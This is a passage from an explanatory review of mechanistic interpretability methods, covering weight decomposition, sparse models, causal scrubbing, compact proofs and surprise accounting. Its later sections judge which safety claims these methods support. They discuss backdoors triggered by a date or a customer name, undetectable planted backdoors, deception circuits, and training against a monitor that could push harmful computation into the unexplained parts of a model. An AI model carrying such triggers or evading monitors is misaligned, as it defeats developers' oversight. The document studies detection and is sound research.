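|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
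| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together, the subcomponents account for nearly everything these matrices do. But when only those marked as important are kept, the model performs no better than the original did about a tenth of the way through training. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this a better result than the 10% figure for GPT-4 with an SAE, because the SAE replaced activations at only one layer. The comparison is very rough because the models differ so much in size.

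Adversarial ablation did far more damage, as measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. After 20 steps of searching for harmful values of m, the divergence from the original model was 0.83, which corresponds to cutting the probability of a typical token by a factor of about 2.3. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal.

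Perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, because an adversary can combine many tiny interference effects from parts that do no useful work on an input. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring it for the ablations that people would realistically perform, on the inputs they care about. That may be reasonable for someone editing a model, but whether the catalogue is complete would then depend on its intended uses.

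In a comparison with transcoders, the researchers first trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When they replaced all four MLPs, VPD increased the loss less for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. This advantage disappeared when they trained both on the same objectives, although VPD still held up better when scored on an objective it had not been trained for.

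VPD's clearer advantage is that it applies to attention, which standard attribution graphs hold fixed. In the model's second layer, 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents are in use. Apart from Δ's contribution, each attention score is a sum over only 720 query-key pairs. One pair, active on nearly every token, directs attention to recent tokens in several heads. Ablating its query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating any other had little effect. A list of heads would have split this one mechanism across several entries.

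### Accounting for a weight and understanding it

The sum with Δ accounts for every weight in the decomposed matrices, but so would a single component containing the whole model. Explaining the model also requires describing what each part does and how the parts interact.

Many subcomponents seem to have clear roles, such as responding to "it" or to opening brackets, but others do not. One that helps the model predict "her" is active on female names but also in scientific text, and the researchers could not work out what another in the bracket circuit predicts. In a test where a language model had to spot the one example that did not activate a given part, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

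Their analysis of one sentence shows how much a small circuit can omit. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for a small set of subcomponents that produces this answer, first with everything else removed and then with everything else adversarially ablated.

| Circuit | Probability of "her", circuit alone | Under adversarial ablation |
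|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts form two readable pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female, and the other signals that a pronoun is likely to follow "lost". Together they give the right answer a higher probability than the full model does, because they lack the pathways that favour other words. The adversarial result shows that the model's answer also depends on parts outside the six. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand all 150 parts of the larger circuit, and even that circuit is not fully robust.

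These graphs also record only how strongly one part influences another on a particular prompt, not the functions that connect the parts, so nobody could calculate the model's output from them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call their own explanations incomplete. The main gap is in how subcomponents combine inside the MLPs' nonlinear functions, which they have only begun to study. They also lack a general measure of how simple a component is, and use rank one as a stand-in.

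As a practical test, the researchers edited the model by hand. They took a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed the direction it writes to so that the model would predict "o", making every emoticon a surprised face. The edit worked, but it also changed some other predictions. For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small additions to a model's weights, to make the same change. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text in general more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. The researchers chose this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The experiment is good evidence that they understood what this subcomponent does, but most of the other 10,000 have not been tested in a comparable way.

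### Models with sparse neurons

Developers could also train models to be easier to explain. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI described weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero. *Sparse Transformer* notes that this produces compact circuits that people can inspect, but itself keeps the weights dense and limits how many neurons can be active.

The main model has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations at each token contribute to its output. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and used them to predict when each would be active. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with about the same loss. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

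The cost in capability depends on how wide the MLPs are. Across 35 models, the loss approximately followed

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons in each MLP divided by the width of the residual stream, and K is the number that can be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, which an MLP 2.3 times wider would offset. Compared with an ordinary model, the price is higher, since the ordinary model with about the same loss had only 1,024 neurons in each MLP, an eighth as many.

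Circuits in the sparse model are small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of the probability it has in the full model. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer reached that level, and the median size was 12. But ablating the 11 neurons still left "eat" with about a fifth of its original probability, so other neurons can partly produce the same prediction. The circuits also include only MLP neurons, which leaves attention unexplained.

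This model is perhaps more useful for testing interpretability methods than for replacing ordinary models. Each MLP output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, so researchers can check whether a dictionary finds them. An SAE and a transcoder were each given exactly 8,192 latents, with eight active at once. The SAE's normalised error was 3.8%, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest latent was 0.465. The transcoder had an error of 1% and a similarity of 0.709. A dictionary can thus leave very little unexplained and still list the wrong parts, even when the right list fits its assumptions exactly. The transcoder's advantage also held for other numbers of active latents and other types of dictionary, which suggests that imitating a computation identifies its parts better than reconstructing its result.

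It is less clear whether these findings apply to ordinary models. The researchers trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse MLPs. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical dense neuron represented, and one dense neuron combined body parts, verbs and expressions of time. This supports the superposition explanation of polysemantic neurons. But because the dense MLP learned by copying a sparse one, the experiment does not show that an MLP trained directly on text contains similar sparse parts. The model was also too small, and its training stories too simple, to test features for abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

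### Shrinking a circuit after training

*Circuit Condensation* (August 2026) starts from an ordinary model and retrains it so that one chosen behaviour depends on fewer connections. Each round has three steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections by estimated importance and cut the weakest, at first 30% of them. A cut connection carries its activation from an altered prompt with a different answer.
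2. Train a low-rank adapter so that the model's output through the remaining connections matches the original model's output.
3. Keep the cut only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than five percentage points and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rises by no more than 5% on a separate set of prompts. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

The method was tested on four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the unchanged model, on average by a factor of 8.1. Running the same search without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 combinations, so most of the reduction came from changing the model.

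Nineteen circuits from individual runs were small enough for every subset of their connections to be tested, 5,952 subsets in all. For 11 of them, no smaller subset was enough for the task. The other eight contained unnecessary connections, and one of these, with 12 connections, could do the task with three. These tests show whether a circuit is minimal, but not whether it is complete. A separate experiment removed each entire circuit from its adapted model. Accuracy on IOI fell from 99% to 52%, about the level of guessing, while removing the same number of random connections left it at 98%.

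Making a circuit smaller can also make it a less complete account of the original model. The condensed IOI circuit for GPT-2 small has 24 heads and includes 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. The nine it lacks include three backup name movers. A circuit found without retraining has 61 heads and includes 25 of the 26.

The adapted models also lost some capability. On ordinary text from Wikipedia, they had a median perplexity 9% higher than the originals, and in the worst case about 70% higher. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell by 5–7 percentage points. The 5% limit did not prevent these losses because it applied to a different set of prompts.

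The condensed circuits still resemble the original models in several ways. They gave the same answer as the originals on a median of 96.5% of test prompts, and nearly all their connections were already among those that EAP-IG ranked as important. They also helped predict the original models' errors, scoring a median of 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Circuits of the same size from the unchanged models scored 0.645, while larger ones, with up to 500 times as many connections, scored 0.981. The condensed circuits are sensitive to the type of ablation, and some failed on every example when the ablation used average activations instead of activations from altered prompts.

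Developers who deployed the adapted model would not need its circuit to match the original, but they would have to accept the loss of capability. They would also have simplified only one behaviour. Condensing IOI made its circuit a median of 16 times smaller under an ordinary search, while circuits for the other three behaviours typically stayed the same size. Repeating the process separately for each behaviour would produce small circuits, each from a different version of the model.

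## Scoring a whole explanation: scrubbing, proofs and surprise

Circuit tests show which parts of a model matter for a behaviour, but usually don't check claims about what those parts compute. Someone could mislabel every head in the IOI circuit and its faithfulness score would stay the same. Causal scrubbing, compact proofs and surprise accounting are attempts to score the whole explanation, including its claims about what each part does.

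### Swapping whatever should not matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a hypothesis by replacing activations in every way the hypothesis implies should be harmless. In one of its examples, a model receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that activation A represents whether the first number is above 3, B whether the second is above 3, and D whether at least one of these is true. Under this hypothesis, the third number and another activation, C, don't matter.

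For the input (5, 6, 7), the test could go as follows:

1. D should represent "true", so choose a random input for which it would also be true, such as (2, 9, 1).
2. For (2, 9, 1), A should represent "false" and B "true". Compute A from a random input whose first number is 3 or less, and B from one whose second number is above 3. Randomise the other numbers that feed into A and B.
3. Compute C from any random input.
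4. Compute D from these replacements, run the rest of the model and record its performance.

Researchers repeat this for many inputs and compare the average performance with the original model's. If the hypothesis is correct, the two should be about the same.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis was that one attention head checks whether the nesting depth ever becomes negative, while two others check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind. Scores were set so that 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct answers. The hypothesis scored 84% or 88% when the researchers also specified how one of the two checks gets its information, depending on which check, and 72% when they specified both. The full test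 combined activations from up to 51 different strings to produce a single answer.

The second experiment tested explanations of induction in a model with two attention layers, using web text on which induction was likely to help. The usual account of the induction circuit recovered only 35%. The researchers then revised the account to let the second-layer head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and use more information from the first layer. They also described three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. The revised account recovered 86%, which means people could describe much of the structure that the simple account omitted.

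The missing 14% is harder to interpret, because it could be many minor details or one important mechanism. In a comment a few months later, one of the method's developers gave lower figures, around 20% for induction and 50% for parentheses, and said they didn't really know what such numbers meant. The team soon stopped working on interpretability, partly because of these results.

A wrong or incomplete explanation can also get a good score. An overlooked mechanism and an overlooked inhibitory head may offset each other, so replacing both with their values on random inputs might not lower the score. For example, the negative name movers in the IOI circuit could hide an omission in this way.

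Replacing related activations independently can even improve performance. If two terms are always both +1 or both −1, their sum has a variance of 4, but choosing them independently reduces it to 2. When that variation is interference that harms the model, an explanation that omits the relationship between the terms scores better than it should. Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If every prompt about a doctor also mentions a hospital, a hypothesis that mislabels a doctor detector as a hospital detector can score as well as the correct one.

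Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would change the score most. An explanation that omitted the inhibitory head would then lose its undeserved credit, but only if the adversary found the head.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

With a mathematical proof, a wrong explanation can't pass by luck. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers. The proofs assume the worst possible values for any part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover. If the explanation is poor, the bound is low but still true.

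The main task was to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to into the output. Position in the sequence hardly matters, and neither does the path from input to output that bypasses the head.

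There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can check them all. This gives a perfect bound, but requires no understanding and would be impossible for a large model. *Compact proofs* need much less computation. The next table shows average results for several of them.

| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
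| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that attention grows with the size of the number | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the direct path, bounding the error carefully | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same, bounding the error more simply | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

Because of a property of these models, the second proof can show that a model handles 5, 12, 40, 9 correctly by checking only the sequences with 40 as their largest number, 9 at the end, and just one other number, either 5 or 12, in the remaining places. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points.

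Shorter proofs have to consider parts of the model separately, which can make their bounds much weaker. Suppose one part contributes 0 when the largest number is even and 10 when it is odd, while another contributes 10 when it is even and 0 when it is odd. Their sum is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums guarantees only 0. A researcher who knows that both parts depend on the same number can add their contributions before taking the minimum. A similar trick raised the third proof's bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

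Gross and colleagues also counted the parameters each proof would still need to describe the model's behaviour if its assumed structure were correct. The number fell from about a billion for the exhaustive check to about 16,000 for the second proof and 8,000 for the third. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds even among proofs of the same type. But the bound alone is not enough to score an explanation, since the exhaustive check gets the best bound without one. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore treats compact proofs as a way to score explanations found by any method on both accuracy and simplicity.

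### When small errors compound

The guarantee in the last row of the table is worse than random guessing because the proof did not tightly bound the effect of a part that barely matters. Multiplying out the matrices that determine attention between numbers gives one main component and a remainder whose largest component is about 620 times smaller. Because multiplying them out takes time, the researchers instead approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way. The resulting bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude too large.

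If 100 errors each have size 0.1 and random signs, their total will typically be about 1, but it will be 10 if all the signs agree. If a model's correct answer leads by 5, the errors will almost certainly not overturn it, but a proof has to rule out the combinations that would, and there may be no short argument that they don't occur. If three successive layers each made the bound ten times too pessimistic, the final bound would be a thousand times too pessimistic.

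Gross and colleagues call this structureless noise. They suspect that many networks have no short, understandable reason why their errors don't build up, so more research into individual parts might not help. But not all of their own remainder was noise, because they also could not shorten the part of the proof about how the head copies numbers, apparently because they did not fully understand that mechanism. Noise and incomplete understanding both make a proof longer or its bound looser, and the score does not distinguish between them.

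### Counting surprise in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, does not expect these guarantees to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* instead proposes estimates made by assuming that parts are unrelated until someone points out a relationship. Such an estimate would put the total of the 100 errors above at around 1. For the max-of-four model, one was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But an estimate can be wrong if the researchers have overlooked a relationship, such as a second neuron that cancels the one they are studying.

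To score these explanations, ARC adds up two kinds of surprise, measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. Each fact about the model that an explanation has to point out adds bits to its total, and so does anything the explanation still leaves unlikely.

ARC uses a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin toss, for a total of 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. Since an OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, each TRUE then carries log₂(4/3), or 0.415, bits of surprise.

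| What the explanation points out | Cost of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, the patterns mean the two halves always give opposite answers. For example, if the top half were "x AND y", the bottom half would be "NOT x OR NOT y". One half is always TRUE, so the last gate always outputs TRUE.

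The third row shows that a necessary step towards a complete explanation may improve the score only slightly. Describing the NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves only slightly more, but the final explanation depends on it.

This method also gives a possible stopping point. ARC's *AlgZoo* counts a model as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. If a network has memorised random facts, a long list of them can therefore be a full explanation, provided no shorter explanation exists. In practice, nobody can measure the bits of optimisation exactly, and the score also depends on how researchers count the facts in an explanation.

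### Full understanding of very small models

*AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has focused on the ones that read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of three examples has 10 parameters, takes two numbers as input and is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the network is linear and explained its accuracy in each. This required checking the signs of the 10 parameters and whether four of them had magnitudes above 1 (14 bits), comparing two coefficients in each of four regions (4 bits), and noticing that the coefficients nearly matched in two others (22 bits). The total of about 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation needed to find such a network, so ARC considers the model fully understood.

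ARC considers a 32-parameter model that reads three numbers more or less understood, but not a 432-parameter model that reads ten. The larger model is right 95.3% of the time, and the researchers could identify the roles of five of its 16 neurons. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others use the largest number that remains when one position is left out, which helps find the second largest overall.

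From this idea, the researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. It outperforms the trained model, but they could not match most of the trained model's neurons to those in the handmade network. The descriptions of the trained model's first five neurons are approximate, with more serious errors for the more complex neurons, and most of the other 11 have dense connections. The unexplained remainder in this model can't simply be a long tail of facts about the world, because the task requires no such facts.

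ARC also has a more practical test. An explanation passes if it can predict a model's average performance from its weights as accurately as running the model on random inputs does, with the same amount of computation. ARC calls such a prediction a mechanistic estimate. Passing is usually easier than reaching full understanding, but ARC would still regard a pass as a major breakthrough for most of the larger models in the collection.

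Progress has been faster for networks with random weights. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, methods developed in 2025 could compete with random sampling on several mathematical problems with random structure, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* extended this work to untrained neural networks. Its algorithm passes an approximate description of the distribution of activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run because the researchers had not optimised the code.

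These results suggest that structureless noise can be manageable when researchers estimate its typical effect instead of guarding against the worst case. They do not yet help with the structure that training creates. The algorithm starts by treating activations as roughly Gaussian and tracks the simplest departures from a Gaussian, but a trained network may depend on much more specific departures. A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that the organisation did not fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying such structure.

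Even if this work succeeds, it may not produce a catalogue people can read. ARC expects some explanations to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use them to make estimates, including estimates of failures too rare to appear in a sample.

### Modular addition

Modular addition is probably the most thoroughly studied example of a nearly complete explanation. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. If p is 113, then 100 and 20 give 7. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how small transformers do this.

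The networks represent each number as an angle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p, so that a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle. Adding numbers then corresponds to adding angles, which the network can do with products of these coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

The sine has a similar formula. The network gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. Because the angles wrap around the circle, the network takes the remainder without a separate step.

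With p = 113 and only the frequency k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.9985, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap. With k = 1 and k = 30, for example, the correct answer scores 2 and the closest wrong answer scores 1.90, so the gap is more than 60 times larger.

The evidence for this algorithm was unusually strong. According to Redwood Research, zeroing the key frequencies greatly increased the loss, while zeroing random other frequencies had no effect, which suggests that the other frequencies were noise for this task. A researcher who later tested the explanation with a version of causal scrubbing said it held up quite well.

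But the algorithm did not apply to every network trained on the task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called it the Clock and found that some networks use a different one, which they named the Pizza, or more complicated procedures. A Pizza network adds the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates:

(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos θ, sin θ), where θ = w(a + b)/2

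The result points along the angle halfway between the two numbers, but its length depends on how far apart they are. If they are on opposite sides of the circle, the length is close to zero, and this frequency contributes very little to the answer. Someone who assumed the network was a Clock would see unexplained variation in the scores, but that variation follows directly from the other algorithm.

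That still left the MLP. A Pizza network has to turn the halfway angle θ into the score cos(2θ − wc), and for some time researchers could describe what went into the MLP and what came out without a compact account of how its neurons produced the result. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues proposed one in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), based on an identity from calculus:

∫ ReLU(cos(θ + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(2θ − wc)

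where φ runs once around the circle. Each neuron computes the ReLU term for its own value of φ and contributes to each answer's score in proportion to the second term. Adding up the neurons approximates the integral, just as adding thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. With 100 neurons at perfectly even spacing, the error would be at most about 0.1% of the largest possible score. A trained network's neurons are less regular, so some error remains, but researchers can now calculate how uneven spacing affects the result instead of treating the whole layer as unexplained.

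Addition modulo p is one example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two of its members. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, combined by performing one rearrangement after another. Researchers had published two different explanations of how networks learn to combine rearrangements, both with experimental support. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to convert these explanations into compact proofs, but neither yielded useful bounds on accuracy. After finding further structure in the networks, they could prove high accuracy for many of them, but not all.

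## Which safety claims need a complete catalogue

Researchers have nearly complete explanations only for very small networks. This limits some claims about the safety of large models more than others. Suppose a company worries that its coding model sometimes puts security flaws into programs. Someone might make any of four claims about the model.

| Claim | In this example | Effect of a large remainder |
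|---|---|---|
| A harmful mechanism is present | The model has a circuit that adds flaws when the prompt names a certain customer | Slight |
| A known mechanism caused this output | That circuit put the flaw in this program | Moderate |
| A known mechanism is absent | The model does not have that circuit | Serious |
| No harmful mechanism of any kind exists | The model has no circuit that would harm anyone | Fatal, unless something limits what the remainder can do |

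### Claims about a mechanism that researchers have found

One well-tested example is enough to show that a harmful mechanism is present. If activating a circuit makes the model write flawed code, and suppressing it stops the flaws on prompts that name a particular customer, the mechanism is present whatever else the model contains. The remainder still affects how often the circuit acts, since an unexplained part of the model might usually suppress it.

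Finding a latent that sounds harmful is much weaker evidence than finding a circuit. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for unsafe code, deception and power-seeking, but claimed only that many seemed plausibly useful for safety. They thought a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits that involve these latents.

Attributing a particular output to a known circuit is harder, because the remainder may contain other causes. Suppose the model writes the flaw whenever an internal score is above 2. If the circuit adds 3 and an unexplained part adds 4, removing the circuit leaves a score of 4 and the flaw remains, even though the circuit alone could have caused it. A failed intervention therefore doesn't show that the circuit is harmless. If the circuit adds 1.5 and the unexplained part adds 1, removing the circuit prevents the flaw, even though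 the circuit could not have caused it alone. So a successful intervention shows that the output depended on the circuit, but not that the circuit is the whole explanation.

### Claims that something is absent

A failed search is good evidence of absence only if the search would probably have succeeded. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that finds no deception circuit but covers only 30% of a model's computation. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that such a circuit existed, that it was equally likely to be anywhere, and that researchers would always recognise it in the part they examined. The chance that it exists is then

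(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 7.2%

so the search has barely changed the answer. With 95% coverage, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. But nobody knows how to measure coverage in this sense, and a circuit may not be equally likely to be anywhere. If developers train a model against a monitor that reads its explained parts, for example, the training might favour harmful computation in the unexplained parts.

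Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state what their analysis covered. For example, researchers could say they found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores, instead of saying that none exists. Barez and colleagues also warn that backup pathways can preserve a behaviour after researchers remove its circuit.

Researchers can test a method for finding a known mechanism on models that have it, but they can't do this for kinds of mechanism that nobody has thought of. To rule out every harmful mechanism, they would need either a full list of what the model contains or a limit on what the unlisted part can do.

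### Enumerative safety

Elhage and colleagues proposed listing all of a model's features as a step towards showing that it will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) calls this approach enumerative safety.

A complete catalogue of features is appealing because there should be far fewer features than prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so nobody could test them all. A billion features would be tiny by comparison. If prompts affect the model's behaviour only through its features, checking every feature might cover all of that behaviour, including dangers nobody had thought to look for.

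Olah (2023) explains in *Interpretability Dreams* why ordinary evaluation is not enough to support a claim such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning usually deals with average performance on a given distribution of inputs, while such a claim concerns the worst case, including inputs outside that distribution. He called the idea of using a complete set of features to support such claims "vague, highly speculative".

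The simplest version of the argument needs five premises:

- the list contains every feature that the model uses;
- the descriptions are correct;
- people can recognise harm by looking at each feature;
- harmless features do not combine into something harmful;
- all of this remains true on new inputs.

The long tail of rare features already makes a full list doubtful. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a personal post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, raises the deeper problem that a system may act on something without representing it explicitly. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search found that it led to better positions on average, without any part of the program representing this reason. Many animals behave as if trying to maximise their reproductive success, although they have no internal representation of that goal. A list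 of a model's features could therefore be complete and still omit a goal that the model effectively pursues.

One reply to this objection is to list mechanisms as well as features, as researchers try to do when they decompose a model's weights. The catalogue would then include a search procedure even if it left out the reasons for the procedure's choices. The post also accepts that models represent many important things explicitly, and its author would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. The objection therefore weakens an exhaustive guarantee much more than it weakens a search for examples of worrying behaviour.

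Even if the list were complete, its descriptions might be wrong because a feature's role can depend on context. The post mentions latents in small Pythia models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one type of sentence. Their strongest activations, however, suggested something more specific. Other features might resemble the counter in a programming loop, which has a definite role but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Researchers can describe what a feature does in each circuit and test those descriptions with interventions. This should work for individual features, but a correct description might have to mention every circuit that uses the feature.

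Elhage and colleagues rejected the premise that people could judge features one at a time. They expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too. A model needs some representation of deception to summarise a crime novel, so finding one does not show that the model deceives its users. They suggested trying to show instead that no deception features take part in certain circuits, such as those that affect what the model tells users about its own work. This is a better test, but it requires a catalogue of circuits as well as features.

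It also requires checking combinations. Features for today's date and for writing code are harmless on their own, but a circuit that combined them to add flaws to code after a certain date would be harmful. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and far more groups of three. Olah hoped that features would fall into families with similar connections, as curve detectors at different orientations do. If a million features formed 1,000 families, researchers would need to check only about 500,000 pairs of families. But most of his examples came from image models, and checking whole families could miss one dangerous exception.

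The requirement that the catalogue hold on new inputs is perhaps the hardest to meet. Elhage and colleagues warned that explanations covering only a narrow range of inputs would not be enough. A dictionary trained on ordinary text may have no latent for a signal absent from that text. Decomposing the weights could in principle avoid this problem, because they are the same for every input. But current methods use a sample of text to learn which components matter, so they may mishandle a component that the network never uses on that sample.

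Nobody has shown that a feature list for any large language model is complete, let alone that it meets the other conditions. Enumerative safety is therefore a research goal, and researchers cannot yet use it to show that a model is safe.

### Small averages and rare failures

A rare danger may barely affect an average score, as with the invented network's check for 777. Suppose a dictionary reconstructs activations perfectly except on one token in a million, where it explains none of the variance. If that token's activation is otherwise typical, the dictionary's FVU is only about 0.000001. But the missing information could be the signal that makes the model write a security flaw.

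Behavioural tests have a similar limitation. If a model fails on a random prompt with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. After a million tests without a failure, the bound is about 3 in a million, which allows up to 3,000 expected failures in a billion similar uses.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in a million tests | Expected failures in a billion uses |
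|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 37% | 1,000 |
| 3 in a million | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 10,000 |

Developers would need about three billion tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one expected failure in a billion uses. A billion uses is a realistic volume, since Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider models that receive billions of queries a day. They also point out that safety evaluations focus on finding harmful prompts and neglect the randomness of the model's answers. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will almost always pass a single test.

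The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. A million prompts made from 1,000 templates might be little more informative than 1,000 independent tests, which give a much weaker bound of 3 in 1,000.

Hostile users break the assumption that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. Suppose the model never fails on ordinary prompts, but one prompt in 1,000 comes from someone trying to make it fail, and 1% of those attempts succeed. A billion prompts would then produce 10,000 failures, more than three times the upper bound, and testing on ordinary prompts would never reveal the problem.

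Unusual circumstances can have the same effect even without a hostile user. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on prompts from earlier years would not show what it does in 2032.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain planted behaviour that no efficient inspection can detect, even with access to the model's internals.

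### Limiting what the remainder can do

Researchers could leave the remainder unexplained if they could prove that it barely changes the score that determines whether a model refuses. Suppose this score is w·h, where h is an activation and w is a direction of length 1. An SAE's error e contributes w·e to the score, which is at most the length of e. If h has length 100 and e accounts for 20% of its squared length, then e has length of about 45 and could change the score by that much. If e pointed in a random direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions, it would typically change the score by only about 0.9. But to guarantee the model's behavior, researchers would have to allow for a change of 45 unless they could show that e never points along w.

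Developers could at least check the error on every input instead of relying on the average. A program can calculate e while the model runs and stop any answer for which e is too large. Developers would still need to calculate how later layers respond to errors of a given size. This is simple for a single score, but research on compact proofs has found that worst-case bounds tend to become very loose over many layers.

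Developers could also remove the error by running the model on ĥ alone. Even if they accepted the loss of performance, which was large for GPT-4, they would still have to interpret ĥ correctly. In the earlier example of words starting with L, a dictionary reconstructed "lion" perfectly while the latent for that initial letter stayed inactive. Reducing or eliminating the error limits the effect of what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, but people can still misinterpret its latents.

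### Flagging outputs produced for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to identify outputs that come from abnormal internal processes, without anyone having to understand those processes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a version in which a defender has a model's weights and a trusted set of examples on which the model behaves normally. For each new input, the defender has to decide whether the mechanisms that produced the output are consistent with the trusted set or absent from it.

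*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested a simple detector on models trained to make systematic errors when the prompt mentioned Bob, but not when it mentioned Alice. The researchers represented each example by the outputs of small classifiers, called probes, at every layer. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new example x was from its centre:

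d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

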